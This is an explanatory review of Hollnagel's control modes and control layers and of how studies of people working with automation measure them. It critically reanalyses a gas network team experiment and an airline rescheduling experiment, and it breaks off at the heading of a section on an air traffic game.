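# Measuring control modes and control layers in studies of people working with automation

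## What control modes and control layers are, and what measuring them requires

Control modes and control layers describe how people and machines together keep a task on course. A control mode describes how orderly and forward-looking control is over a period, ranging from almost random choice of the next action to planning well ahead. A control layer is one of several control loops that run at the same time, from second-by-second corrections up to the choice of a goal. Both ideas come from Erik Hollnagel, a human factors and safety researcher, and belong to cognitive systems engineering, the approach to human-machine work that he and David Woods developed from the early 1980s. Hollnagel published the modes as the Contextual Control Model (COCOM) in *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control* (1993). He and Woods presented the layers as the Extended Control Model (ECOM), alongside COCOM,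 in their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*.

Researchers have since applied the two models to airline cockpits, gas networks, fire service command, cars, ships and hospitals. Analysts can't use either model as it stands to sort observations. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues argued in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026) that an analyst first has to anchor the models in a particular line of work, and needs to know that work well. This step is called operationalisation, and it means setting the rule that turns a concept into something people can observe and record. An invented example is "a minute counts as scrambled if nobody on the team can give a reason for the last action". An analyst using a different rule might label the same minute of video differently.

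### People and machines as one unit

A control mode is a property of a joint cognitive system. *The Control Of Unpredictable Systems* (Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund, 2002) defines a cognitive system as anything that can change its behaviour based on experience so as to hold off disorder. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* handbook defines it more simply as a system that can control what it does. Two or more cognitive systems, whether people or machines, form a joint cognitive system when they work towards a common goal. A joint cognitive system is defined by what it does rather than by its parts, so the analyst draws its boundary to suit the question. A study of landings might treat two pilots and the autopilot as the system, while a study of delays might also include the airline's operations room.

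This choice of unit affects measurement. If the mode belongs to the crew and the automation together, one pilot's account of how things felt is evidence about only part of the system.

Control means steering events. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003) counts a driver and car as in control if nothing unexpected happens, or if they can avoid the unwanted outcomes when something does. This idea rests on a cycle that Hollnagel adapted from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Suppose someone driving to an airport believes the motorway is clear. That understanding leads to an action, taking the motorway. The action combines with things outside the driver's power, such as an accident ahead, to produce an event, a line of brake lights. The event changes the driver's understanding, which leads to a new action, leaving at the next exit, and the cycle repeats. The cycle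 includes both feedback control, in which people correct a deviation after it appears, and feedforward control, in which they act on what they expect.

Nobody can rely on feedforward alone, because that would take perfect knowledge of every future disturbance. Feedback is limited too, by what Weinberg and Weinberg (cited by Johansson and colleagues) named the fundamental regulator paradox. A regulator is meant to remove variation, but variation is its main source of information about how well it is working. An outside observer has a similar problem, because a smooth hour in a control room may mean that the team planned well or that the hour was easy. This is a good reason to study control while something is going wrong.

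### The four control modes

Hollnagel treated control as a continuous dimension, with a high degree of it at one end and little or none at the other, and marked off four regions. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, describe them for control room operators:

- In scrambled control the situation is unpredictable to the operator, who acts on impulse and sometimes in panic. Most errors occur here.
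- In opportunistic control the operator follows whatever stands out, such as an alarm or a flashing light, and falls back on habit.
- In tactical control the operator uses known rules and procedures to plan the next few steps, though the immediate situation still has a strong pull.
- In strategic control the operator takes the global view, with long-term plans and higher-level goals in mind.

Hollnagel and Woods later described each mode by four parameters. The table follows the version that *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012) reproduces from Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book. Woltjer and colleagues worked from the same scheme.

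| Control mode | Subjectively available time | Number of goals | Selection of action | Evaluation of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Inadequate | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Random | Rudimentary |
| Opportunistic | Just adequate | One or two, competing | From habit and association | Concrete |
| Tactical | Adequate | Several, but limited | From plans and experience | Detailed |
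| Strategic | Abundant | Several | From models and predictions | Elaborate |

The number of goals is how many aims the system is pursuing at once. Evaluation of outcome is how thoroughly people check what their last action achieved, and selection of action is where the next action comes from. Feigh and Pritchett, in *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, illustrate the control modes with an airline operations manager who repairs flight schedules disrupted by storms and breakdowns. They expect a manager in strategic control to gather information widely, work out several repairs and compare them on more than one criterion. In tactical control, the manager would follow a procedure and consult the usual sources. In opportunistic control, the manager would work on the flight most obviously in trouble and accept the first repair that met the minimum requirements.

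Hollnagel regarded one of the four, subjectively available time, as a main determinant of control. It is the amount of time people feel they have to understand, decide and act. Lindbom and colleagues describe how it affects the rest of the model. When time is short, people search for less information and take the first acceptable option, if they have one. They can pursue only one basic goal, such as staying physically safe, and they have no time to check results. A loud alarm can then pull them away from what they were doing.

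The time people feel they have differs from the time on the clock. Feigh and Pritchett distinguish the two by calling the time that the problem allows the "resolution time horizon". According to Stanton and colleagues, felt time depends on the actual time available, how fast the process changes, how competent the person is, what backup the organisation provides and how good the interface is. For example, ten minutes can be plenty for an expert but too little for a novice.

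A person's actions also change how much time they feel they have. Someone in scrambled control who takes a wrong action ends up further from the goal with less time left, and panics more. A right action brings the goal closer, so the person feels that there is more time and regains some control. COCOM therefore describes movement between modes as much as the modes themselves. Lindbom and colleagues describe control in the model as the ability to hold a mode despite disturbances and to regain it after losing it. A study that gives a whole session one mode label cannot show whether someone held a mode or regained it.

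The columns in the table are not independent. A shortage of time tends to degrade the other three, so four entries that agree are weaker evidence than four separate signs would be. The table also does not specify what to do when the columns disagree, as may happen when a crew has plenty of time but still acts from habit. The researcher has to decide which parameter takes priority, or allow labels in between, as Woltjer and colleagues did with entries such as "tactical" with aspects of "opportunistic".

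### The four control layers

Control layers, unlike control modes, describe how drivers pursue several goals at once. Earlier models of driving already had levels. John Michon's 1985 scheme, for instance, had planning at the top, manoeuvring in the middle and basic vehicle control at the bottom, and Michon wanted a model to explain how control switches from one level to another at the right moment. Hollnagel and colleagues objected that this puts control on only one level at a time. In a project at Saab Automobile, they described driving as four simultaneous loops, each a version of the same cycle of understanding, action and event.

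The trip to the airport involves all four layers. Targeting sets the destination (the terminal) and the criteria for the drive (arriving safely and by two o'clock). Monitoring keeps track of the car in relation to its surroundings, including the route, fuel, road signs and traffic hazards, and produces plans for the layers below. Regulating turns a plan into specific targets, such as a speed, a lane, or a gap in which to overtake a lorry. Tracking makes the small, continuous corrections to steering and speed that hold the car to those targets.

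The loops also affect one another. If the airline brings the flight forward, the change starts at targeting and passes down to the lower loops, where it may lead to riskier overtaking. Disturbances can also travel upwards. When a safety system intervenes on a wet bend, it disturbs tracking first, then the driver's choice of speed and, if the disturbance is serious enough, the plan for the journey. Hollnagel and colleagues hold that effective control means control on every layer at once, so a driver who steers well but missed the turning some miles back is still failing at monitoring.

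They also estimated what each layer asks of the driver:

| Control layer | Attention it demands | How often it occurs | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | High and concentrated | Seldom, mostly before the journey | Minutes |
| Monitoring | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | Regularly for the car, continuously for traffic | Ten minutes to the whole journey |
| Regulating | High for unusual manoeuvres | Very often in town, less in the country | One second to one minute |
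| Tracking | None | Continuously | Under one second |

Using four control layers is a matter of convenience. Hollnagel and Woods wrote that assuming several layers is crucial to the approach, but the exact number is not. Woltjer and colleagues tried three and five layers before settling on four for the cockpit, and they defined each layer themselves.

### Why modes and layers need different measurements

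The 2003 driving paper introduces tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting as "modes or levels of control", which is confusing because they are layers, not modes in the sense of COCOM. Two drivers on the way to the same airport can have all four layers active and still be in different modes. Both steer, choose speeds, watch the road and have a flight to catch, but one checked the traffic beforehand and has a second route ready, while the other swerves into whichever lane seems to be moving.

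To measure a mode, a researcher divides the activity into periods and judges the quality of control in each. Researchers choose different period lengths. Stanton and colleagues labelled every minute, while Woltjer and colleagues labelled whole phases of a flight. A long period can hide a brief lapse into scrambled control, and a very short one may contain too little behaviour to show whether anyone had a plan.

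Measuring control layers means sorting activities by layer. Several activities may overlap in the same second, so the record has to show what was going on at each layer, when, and whether anything passed from one layer to the next. The sorting depends on purpose as much as on visible movement. A glance at the speedometer belongs to regulating if the driver is checking the speed against a limit, but is closer to monitoring or targeting if the driver is working out the time of arrival.

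No single source of data suits all the layers, judging by the durations and demands in the table. Tracking takes less than a second and needs no attention, so drivers can say little about it, and instruments will record it far better than interviews. Targeting may take place at home before the drive, where a camera behind the windscreen would not record it, so the researcher would have to ask the driver about it.

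### What an observer can see

None of the four parameters in the mode table is directly visible. When Lindbom and colleagues built their protocol, they classed all four as non-observable and looked for outward signs elsewhere, for example in how the team searched for information. An observer can watch a team telephone the police, but must ask about or infer how many goals the team had in mind at that moment and whether it felt rushed.

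Self-reports and ratings from recordings both have drawbacks. People can report how much time they felt they had, but only afterwards or by interrupting the task, and a good or bad result may affect what they remember. Raters who infer the parameters from recordings don't disturb the task, but they have to guess what the person felt. Woltjer and colleagues had raters judge subjectively available time, evaluation of outcome and selection of action. They did not use the number of goals as a primary indicator because they found it too hard to operationalise. An easily collected automatic indicator of the mode would avoid both problems, but Feigh and Pritchett reported that their earlier work had found none.

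Inference from behaviour also risks circularity. Suppose a rater sees hurried, disjointed actions, concludes that the crew felt short of time, and therefore labels the period scrambled. The study cannot then use those labels as evidence that lack of time causes scrambled control, because the rater inferred the lack of time from the behaviour. Testing that claim requires separate information about time, such as a deadline that the experimenter sets or a rating from the crew.

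Any of these methods should meet two standards, rater agreement and validity. Rater agreement is how often independent coders give the same label to the same stretch of activity. Correlation between coders is a looser test, because if one coder always places a team exactly one mode above the other coder's choice, the correlation is perfect even though the two never agree. Validity is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. Agreement does not guarantee validity, since two coders who labelled every noisy minute as scrambled could agree completely but would have measured noise instead of control mode.

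### Whether the modes form a ranking

The four control modes do not clearly form a scale from worst to best. Hollnagel gave some support for ranking them in 1993, when he wrote that strategic control should bring more efficient and robust performance and thus be "the ideal to strive for". But according to Lindbom and colleagues, Hollnagel and Woods prefer no mode to any other in their 2005 book, because the right level of control depends on the context and shifting between modes is part of how people adapt to a complex environment.

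Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues take an intermediate position in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*. They quote the 1993 passage and speak of higher and lower modes, but they expect the best performance from the mode that fits the situation. A person who misjudges the time available may start comparing options in detail and run out of time before choosing one. Feigh and colleagues suggest that such over-optimistic attempts led to some of the poor results in their experiment.

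Much of the dispute disappears once the amount of control is separated from its value. All the authors discussed here accept that the modes are ordered by amount of control, with evaluation running from rudimentary to elaborate and time from inadequate to abundant. More control may not be better, though, because planning takes time, and a driver whose car begins to skid has no use for a comparison of routes. Stanton and colleagues also describe explorative control, a form of opportunistic control in which operators facing something unusual try out alternative solutions to learn about the problem, which may well be sensible. Scrambled control is harder to defend because it is difficult to think of a situation that calls for random action. The view that no mode is preferable is therefore much more convincing for the upper three modes than for all four.

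The distinction matters when researchers use modes as scores. Woltjer and colleagues scored scrambled control as 1 and strategic control as 4, with fractions in between, and described the scale as highly simplified. Feigh and colleagues placed the four modes at 1, 4, 7 and 10 on a ten-point scale. Both scales make the step from scrambled to opportunistic control the same size as the step from tactical to strategic control, but nothing in the table of parameters supports this. Averages are therefore hard to interpret. On the four-point scale, a crew that spends half a flight in strategic control and half in scrambled control averages 2.5, the same as a crew that splits its time equally between tactical and opportunistic control.

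Even a sound scale of the amount of control would not measure how good a team's control was. If the best mode is the one that fits the situation, a researcher who wants to grade a team also needs a record of what the situation demanded at each point, including how much time was actually available, and has to compare the team's mode with those demands.

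## Coding teams from video: the gas network experiment

Stanton and colleagues published the first independent test of COCOM in 2001, eight years after Hollnagel set out the model. Using a simulated gas network, they tested whether a coder watching a team on video could reliably tell the four control modes apart, and whether teams moved through the modes in order, as Hollnagel proposed, or jumped between distant ones. They also compared teams in different working arrangements to see whether some gave people more chance to plan.

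### The task and the coding

The researchers recruited 96 people and put them in 24 teams of four. Their average age was 26, about three quarters were students, and roughly half had no engineering experience. Each team trained for an hour and then ran the network for about an hour. The results therefore describe beginners in new teams, and Stanton and colleagues recommended that later work use more established teams.

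Each member controlled one area of the network. Gas entered the area through a regulator, which worked like a tap. Customers drew gas at changing rates, and the member learned of a change only after it had happened. A member who was running short could let in more gas, take some from a storage tank called the holder, or use gas stored under pressure in the pipes. The pressure had to stay between 10 and 38 bar, preferably close to 10, and the stock at the end of the simulated day had to match the stock at the start.

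Any change in the total flow to the four areas carried a heavy financial penalty. If the north needed more gas, the team could avoid the penalty only by reducing the flow to another area at the same time. Members were free to act alone, but four decisions that each made sense for one area could together change the total and trigger the penalty.

Half the teams had their members together in one room, while the rest had members in separate places who communicated by video and telephone. In each group, half the teams used a "virtual" interface, a three-dimensional picture of the valves, pipes and holder. The other half used an "abstract" interface, which plotted six measures of the system as the corners of a red hexagon. Teams tried to make this hexagon match a regular green one that showed the ideal state. Each of the four conditions had six teams.

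One researcher then labeled each minute of the video and sound recordings with one of the four modes. A second researcher, trained in the same system, coded three tapes chosen at random. The two sets of labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.793, which is not a rate of agreement. Stanton and colleagues described the modes only in general terms and did not list the remarks or actions that would determine the label for a doubtful minute.

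### Moves between modes

The teams changed mode 280 times, or about 12 times each, so a mode lasted around five minutes on average. Lindbom and colleagues' protocol, which gives a team one label per five minutes, would therefore miss many of these changes. The table gives Stanton and colleagues' counts, with totals.

| From / to | Strategic | Tactical | Opportunistic | Scrambled | All departures |
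|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | – | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Tactical | 5 | – | 87 | 3 | 95 |
| Opportunistic | 0 | 77 | – | 44 | 121 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 0 | 45 | – | 45 |
| All arrivals | 5 | 94 | 134 | 47 | 280 |

Only five moves skipped a mode. Two went from strategic straight to opportunistic control, and three from tactical straight to scrambled. Stanton and colleagues counted all five as contrary to COCOM, but their introduction had allowed for some direct movement between tactical and scrambled control, so only the first two broke the prediction as they first stated it.

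Five skips in 280 moves sounds like very few, but it depends on how many there would be if order played no part. Suppose that a team leaving a mode lands in one of the other three in proportion to how often teams arrived in each of them overall. For a team leaving tactical control, the three possible destinations have 5, 134 and 47 arrivals. Scrambled control accounts for 47 of these 186, or about 25%, so about 24 of the 95 moves out of tactical control should have gone straight to scrambled. Three did. The same calculation for each mode gives these figures:

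| Mode the team left | Moves out | Skips expected by chance | Skips observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 19 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Tactical | 95 | 24.0 | 3 |
| Opportunistic | 121 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Scrambled | 45 | 19.1 | 0 |
| Total | 280 | 59.8 | 5 |

About 60 skips would be expected by chance, twelve times as many as the coder recorded. The gap remains if moves between tactical and scrambled control count as allowed. Those moves make up about 42 of the 60 expected skips, so excluding them leaves 18 expected and 2 observed.

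The counts are less informative about moves between the two ends of the scale. No team moved directly between strategic and scrambled control, but teams were so seldom in strategic control that the baseline predicts only about four such moves. Stanton and colleagues thought that conditions in the simulation might never have changed fast enough to cause a direct move, or that the coding scheme might explain why none were seen.

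They also concluded that control did not gradually deteriorate over the hour, since teams often moved back up from scrambled to opportunistic control and from opportunistic to tactical. This is true of the lower three modes, where upward and downward moves nearly balance, but teams left strategic control 19 times and entered it only 5 times. If the record is unbroken, at least 14 of the 24 teams must have started in strategic control and finished in another mode. Most teams seem to have discussed the big picture at the start and rarely returned to it. That may not be a failure of control, since it makes sense to settle a plan early, and there is little left to plan towards the end of a one-hour exercise.

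### How the coding could produce gradual change

Any quantity that changes smoothly would beat the chance baseline. Hourly temperatures sorted into cold, cool, warm and hot would rarely move directly from cold to hot, too. The result fits Hollnagel's idea that control is a continuous dimension, but it is no evidence for his account of what moves people along that dimension, such as a shortage of subjectively available time.

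Some of the smoothness may also have come from the coder. A person who plays a tape from beginning to end knows what label the previous minute received. Suppose minute 20 was clearly tactical, and in minute 21 everyone starts pressing buttons and talking at once. A coder who expects control to slip one step at a time may call minute 21 opportunistic and wait until minute 22 to call the team scrambled. The record would then contain two orderly moves where the team had made one jump. The coder in this study belonged to the group that was testing for orderly moves. The second coder's labels don't rule this out, because someone trained in the same system could easily share the expectation.

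Even a coder with no expectations could produce the pattern. If a team goes from tactical to scrambled control halfway through a minute, that minute contains both planning and panic, and the coder could naturally compromise on "opportunistic". Also, when a team is on the border between tactical and opportunistic control, labelling one minute differently from those around it adds two moves between neighbouring modes, one there and one back. Of the 280 moves, 164 (59%) were between these two modes, and nobody can tell from the counts how many were real.

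A better test would be to cut the recordings into one-minute clips, shuffle them, and give them to coders who don't know the hypothesis. If skips were still rare once the clips were back in order, the coders' expectations could not be the reason. Mixed minutes would still need shorter clips or a separate label. But a single one-minute clip may not show whether an action belongs to a plan the team made earlier.

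### Working together and working apart

Stanton and colleagues compared the time teams spent in each mode and concluded that working in the same room encouraged planning. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which suits small samples because it relies only on the order of the scores. With six teams in each condition, comparing two conditions gives 36 pairs of teams, one from each condition. U is the number of pairs that go against the overall trend, with a tie counting as half, so a U of 2.5 means that 33.5 of the 36 pairs followed the trend.

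The four conditions form six pairs, so comparing them all gives six chances of a false alarm. Stanton and colleagues said they corrected for this with the Bonferroni method, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. For six comparisons, the threshold is 0.0083. They did not state the threshold they used, but their results can be checked with the exact form of the test. There are 924 ways to divide twelve teams into two groups of six, and the exact test counts how many give a difference at least as extreme as the observed one, in either direction.

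| Difference in time spent | What differed between the teams | U | Exact two-sided p | Below 0.0083? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical: together with virtual interface > apart with abstract | Location and interface | 0.5 | 0.0043 | Yes |
| Scrambled: apart with virtual > together with abstract | Location and interface | 1.0 | At most 0.0065 | Yes |
| Tactical: together with abstract > apart with abstract | Location | 2.5 | At least 0.0087 | No |
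| Scrambled: apart with virtual > together with virtual | Location | 2.5 | At least 0.0087 | No |
| Opportunistic: apart with abstract > apart with virtual | Interface | 2.5 | At least 0.0087 | No |

All three results at U = 2.5 miss the threshold. Even a U of 2 with no ties would give a p-value of 8/924, or 0.0087, and a U of 2.5 cannot give a lower one. The results may miss only narrowly, and they would probably meet the threshold in a one-sided test, but Stanton and colleagues had not predicted which arrangement would do best.

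Both results that pass compare teams that differed in location and interface at once, so they can't show which of the two mattered. The comparisons that isolate location are among those that fail.

A stricter correction would also count the four modes, since the researchers tested each one separately. Six pairs of conditions times four modes makes 24 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0021. The smallest p-value that two groups of six can produce is 2 in 924, or 0.0022, so no result could have passed, however large the difference.

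This is mostly a problem with the analysis, because the design allowed a stronger test of location. Stanton and colleagues wrote that their data were unsuitable for a two-way analysis of variance, the standard way to separate two influences. They could instead have compared all 12 teams that worked together with all 12 that worked apart, using a permutation test that shuffles the location labels within each interface. This test might well have found an effect, since all four differences that involve location favour the teams in one room.

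A more serious doubt is whether the coder could detect planning that nobody voiced. Members who worked apart talked less, and in some trials nobody spoke for the first several minutes. Stanton and colleagues thought this might explain why these teams spent less time in strategic and tactical control. But a person who silently works out the next three adjustments is also planning, and the video shows only someone looking at a screen. Their chart of average times also has a fifth label, "no interaction", which they left out of their description of the coding. Time under that label cannot count as tactical, so quiet teams would score lower on planning even if their members planned just as much. The coder could also see from the recording whether a team shared a room.

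The researchers' observations of the tapes do suggest a real difference. In shared rooms, some members coordinated the team and handed out tasks, others did the arithmetic for everyone, and people quickly helped a teammate who was confused. Members who worked apart with the abstract interface tended to work alone and acted when the red hexagon became badly distorted, even though they had less to look at and should have had more time to plan. The best-performing team worked in one room with the abstract interface, and Stanton and colleagues credited its constant planning and feedback. But that is one team, and the researchers did not report whether, across all 24 teams, those that spent more time in the higher modes ran the network better.

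### Activities in real control rooms

Neville Stanton and Melanie Ashleigh had already studied teams at work in an energy distribution company, in *A Field Study of Team Working in a New Human Supervisory Control System* (2000). They did not use the control modes there. As Stanton and colleagues describe it, the field study sorted behaviour into five categories:

- Planning covered strategic planning and driving the system.
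- Awareness covered keeping track of the state of the system.
- Sharing covered passing on one's own knowledge of the system or that of others.
- Driven covered responding to the system in real time.
- Other covered everything else.

Teams observed in winter did more planning and awareness work than teams observed in summer. Newer teams shared more information than teams that had been together for over ten months, perhaps because their members were still getting to know one another. The field study also compared hierarchical teams with heterarchical ones, which have no fixed chain of command. One hierarchical team spent more time on system-driven activity than the heterarchical team observed in the same season. The 2001 paper generalized this difference to hierarchical and heterarchical teams as a whole, and suggested that heterarchical teams might perform better.

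That suggestion depends on two further assumptions by Stanton and colleagues. They treated planning and awareness as strategic control and driven activity as reactive control, and they took strategic control to be superior. The two schemes match only loosely. An operator who checks pressures every few minutes is maintaining awareness, but may be doing so in tactical control, because a procedure requires it, or in opportunistic control, because they happened to notice a number on the screen. Sharing has no counterpart among the modes, since people pass on information both when they are planning and when they are panicking.

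The five categories sort activities, so they are closer to control layers than to control modes. They are probably easier to code than modes, because an observer can hear someone pass on a pressure reading without judging how far ahead that person is thinking. But a team could spend the same number of minutes on each activity on two days and be in a different mode each day.

The seasonal result shows a problem with comparing teams in the field. If the time of year changes how much planning people do, a team observed in January may look more strategic than one observed in July only because the work is different. In the laboratory, all the teams had the same task.

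### One mode for several people

The coder gave one label to each minute of the gas network recordings, although each minute showed four people. Stanton and colleagues did not explain how to choose the label when the four behaved differently. For example, the north and south members might agree on a plan and the east member follow it, while the west member misreads the display and turns the regulator almost at random. A coder who went by the majority would label the team tactical, while one who went by the member with least control would label it scrambled. A coder who mostly listens to the conversation will hear planning and may not notice the west member at all.

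The opposite case is harder. Suppose all four members follow careful plans for their own areas without telling each other. Each is in tactical control, but together they change the total flow in a way none of them foresaw, and the team incurs the penalty. No average of the members' control modes would show this. Nobody is controlling the total flow, which is what the coder has to check if the joint cognitive system is the whole team with its machines.

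The difficulty goes beyond COCOM. In *Social Cybernetics of Team Performance Variability*, Henning, Bizarro and colleagues point out that researchers readily describe teams as pursuing goals but are reluctant to examine the scientific basis of this behaviour. They add that researchers conceive of control inconsistently at the level of the team and of its members.

One way forward is to label the control mode of each team member as well as that of the team. *Strategy Selection in Teams* (Paladugu, Nijveldt and colleagues, 2022) did this using COCOM, with two-person teams in Blocks World for Teams, a computer simulation in which players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them. When the researchers varied the time pressure, both the players and the pairs adapted their modes to keep up their performance.

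The experimenters set the time pressure themselves, so they did not have to infer it from hurried behaviour, which would have been circular. The result also fits the view that the best mode is the one that suits the situation.

In a team of two, players in different modes have no majority, so researchers have to choose a rule for assigning the team's mode. That rule also determines what a study of both individuals and teams can discover. If researchers calculate the pair's mode from the two players' modes, the individual and team results will tend to change together, and finding that both respond to time pressure is largely one result reported twice. To learn whether a team can lose control while its members keep theirs, one coder would need to label the individuals and another the team, without seeing each other's labels.

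Paladugu's experiment came from Martijn IJtsma's laboratory at Ohio State University, where Connor Kannally and colleagues studied the same subject in *An Exploratory Study of Contextual Control Modes in Teamwork* (2025). The laboratory also studies teams of people and robots. These teams are even harder to code because a robot's pauses and movements may look the same whether its software has planned ten steps ahead or one. A coder would need the software's records as well as the video.

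## Asking people to rate their own control mode: airline rescheduling and air traffic games

A coder watching a video can miss planning that nobody says aloud. The operator probably knows whether there was a plan, so asking is the simplest way to find out. Two experiments did this with individuals. Feigh and colleagues had students repair an airline's flight schedule, and Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich (2026), in *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure*, had people play an air traffic control game. Both research groups concluded that planning ahead can go badly when people lack the time or mental resources to carry it through.

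### Repairing a flight schedule against the clock

Feigh and colleagues presented their experiment in a 2005 conference paper and a 2007 journal version. They analysed data from 16 undergraduates with an average age of 22 and no experience of airline scheduling. (The conference paper lists 12 men and 5 women, which makes 17.) Each student managed a small imaginary airline with four airports, four aircraft and 12 to 16 flights. Bad weather or a maintenance problem had disrupted the schedule, and the student had to repair it so that as few passengers as possible were stranded, while following a few rules, such as ending every flight by midnight.

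After a practice run, each student did four runs with time limits of 3, 8, 13 and 18 minutes. The researchers varied the order of the limits and the disruption paired with each one, so that neither practice nor an easy disruption would favour any limit. A final run always had an eight-minute limit and included a surprise two minutes in, when the student learned that an aircraft had to divert to another airport because of a bomb threat.

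The researchers explained the four control modes at the start, using Hollnagel's descriptions. At the end of each run, the students wrote down their solution and the number of passengers it stranded. They also marked the mode they had used for most of the run on a ten-point scale from scrambled to strategic, and stated whether they had changed mode during the run. A mark of 5 or 6 is ambiguous, since it could mean steady control between opportunistic and tactical or a run split between the two.

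Students generally rated their control as more strategic when they had more time (F = 5.348, p = 0.008). F compares the differences between time limits with the variation the limits don't explain, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if the limits made no difference. Ratings for the three-minute runs differed from those for the 13-minute runs (p = 0.017) and the 18-minute runs (p = 0.007), but ratings did not rise steadily with every extra five minutes.

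Because the experimenters set the time limits, these ratings are better evidence that time affects control than a coder's impression that a hurried team has lost control. However, the students knew both the time limit and the definitions of the control modes, and a student who has just had three minutes for a difficult puzzle can guess that "strategic" is not the expected answer. The choice of disruption also affected the ratings (F = 3.989, p = 0.024), so time was not the only influence on how much control the students felt they had.

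### Mouse clicks and requests for information

Feigh and colleagues also looked for a way to detect a person's control mode without interrupting the work, so that a decision aid could change its display automatically when the mode changed. Software recorded the average time between mouse clicks. The researchers then used a regression to predict the mode rating from this average, the time limit, and the student's use of outside information. The time between clicks did not contribute significantly to the prediction.

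Several things could explain this. The interface had buttons for commands, so a burst of clicks could come from a student who was panicking or one who was entering a plan. A long pause could mean careful comparison or confusion. Students also had pencil and paper, and the software could not record what they worked out there.

Clicking pace did predict how frustrated the students felt (F = 6.111, p = 0.016). Instead of averaging the pace over a whole run, researchers could look at the order of commands, for instance whether a student checked the later flights before cancelling an earlier one.

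Outside information looks more promising. Some facts about the schedule were not on the computer, just as a real manager has to get some facts from colleagues elsewhere. These facts were helpful but not essential, and getting them took time. Feigh and colleagues therefore took a student's use of them as a sign that the student felt there was enough time for tactical or strategic control. In a regression that also included clicking pace and workload ratings, the share of outside information a student used helped predict the mode rating.

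That regression left out the time limit, though, and students used more outside information when they had longer (r = 0.653, r² = 0.43). The time limit accounts for about 43% of the variation in how much they looked up, so outside information may have predicted the mode rating largely because both depended on the time limit. The regression with clicking pace did include the time limit, but Feigh and colleagues gave no separate result for outside information there. A designer needs to know whether, among runs with the same limit, the students who looked up more also rated their control as more strategic.

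Without a reliable indicator of the user's control mode, Feigh and colleagues leaned towards an "adaptable" decision aid, in which the user switches between displays, over an "adaptive" one that switches by itself. Feigh and Pritchett then planned a prototype along these lines because they thought people could assess their own mode "to some degree". In *Incorporating multiple patterns of activity into the design of cognitive work support systems*, Feigh (2011) reported an evaluation of a prototype with experts. The experts' patterns of activity differed clearly between modes, and a design that supported one mode disrupted work in modes it was not meant for. Choosing the wrong display can therefore do harm, so users have to judge their mode correctly while they work, but a manager sliding towards scrambled control may be too busy to notice.

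### Mode ratings compared with workload ratings

A mode rating would add little if it were only another way of reporting a heavy workload. Feigh and colleagues checked this with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It has six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration, and the person's view of their own performance. NASA's manual defines the overall score as an average of the six ratings, weighted by how much each source contributed to the person's workload. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) compared versions with and without the weighting step and favoured the full version because it gave more insight while placing a reasonable burden on participants. Feigh and colleagues analysed the six raw ratings separately, so their results concern particular aspects of workload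 and not the overall score.

Workload ratings of frustration, performance and temporal demand helped to predict the mode rating, but ratings of mental demand, physical demand and effort did not, which suggests that students could work equally hard in quite different modes. The time limit affected only the temporal demand subscale. Feigh and colleagues saw these results as support for Hollnagel's view that a control mode is more than a direct result of workload.

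Disappointment may explain why frustration and perceived performance were related to the control mode ratings. The students had just counted the passengers they had stranded, and a disappointed student may have given poor ratings for performance, frustration and control alike. The mode rating would then partly reflect how well students thought the run had gone, rather than only their control mode. It would not have been an accurate measure of performance either, because the students' ratings of their own performance did not predict how well their solutions ranked.

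The analysis may also have exaggerated the links between ratings. The 16 students did four runs each, and some of the reported p-values fit a calculation that treats the 64 runs as independent observations. For example, on that assumption, the F of 3.206 for physical demand, with two predictors, gives the reported p of 0.047. But runs by the same student are related. A student who habitually gives negative ratings would contribute four points that connect high frustration with low control, even if neither rating changed from run to run. If Feigh and colleagues analysed the mode ratings in the same way, part of the connection may come from differences between students.

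### Where the conclusions depart from the tests

The conference paper is inconsistent about several of its own findings. Sometimes the discussion claims less than the tests support and sometimes more.

| Topic | Result of the tests | Interpretation by Feigh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | Helped to predict the mode rating | Discussion: no observable indicator predicted mode. Conclusion: mode was related to information sought |
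| Temporal demand | Helped to predict the mode rating | Discussion: only performance and frustration ratings did. Conclusion: temporal demand was related too |
| Actual performance | No overall difference between modes; one pair of modes differed | Mode ratings correlated with performance |
| Surprise diversion | No significant effect on reported changes of mode | Students changed mode in response to the change in the task |

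The results section and the conclusion agree on outside information and temporal demand, but the discussion understates these findings. It even lists the time limit among the indicators that failed to predict the mode rating, although the effect of time was the experiment's main result.

The claim about performance is too strong. The researchers ranked the best four solutions to each puzzle from one to four, gave every other valid solution a five, and gave invalid or incomplete ones a six. These ranks did not differ between the self-rated modes in an overall test. When the modes were compared in pairs, scrambled and opportunistic differed (p = 0.033), but with six pairs, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent. The contrast with workload is also weak, because Feigh and colleagues used a different kind of test,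 a regression, to conclude that workload ratings did not predict performance.

The effect of the surprise is harder to interpret. Ten of the 16 students reported changing mode during that run, and Feigh and colleagues attributed the changes to the diversion. But students had answered the same question after the ordinary runs, and the researchers do not report how many said they had changed mode then, so ten may be the usual number. They found no significant effect of the surprise on reported changes. They added that the surprise predicted the mode rating once it was in the regression, but the figure they gave (F = 5.900) is for the whole regression, which was already significant without the surprise.

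The surprise did affect the ratings of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration. The workload questionnaire may have been more sensitive than the mode rating, because students rated the mode they had used for most of the run. A student who lost control for one minute and recovered could accurately give the same mode rating as before. Practice may also have hidden an effect, since the run with the surprise always came last. Everyone also had the same puzzle in that run, and the puzzle had affected mode ratings earlier.

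### Experience and mental resources in an air traffic game

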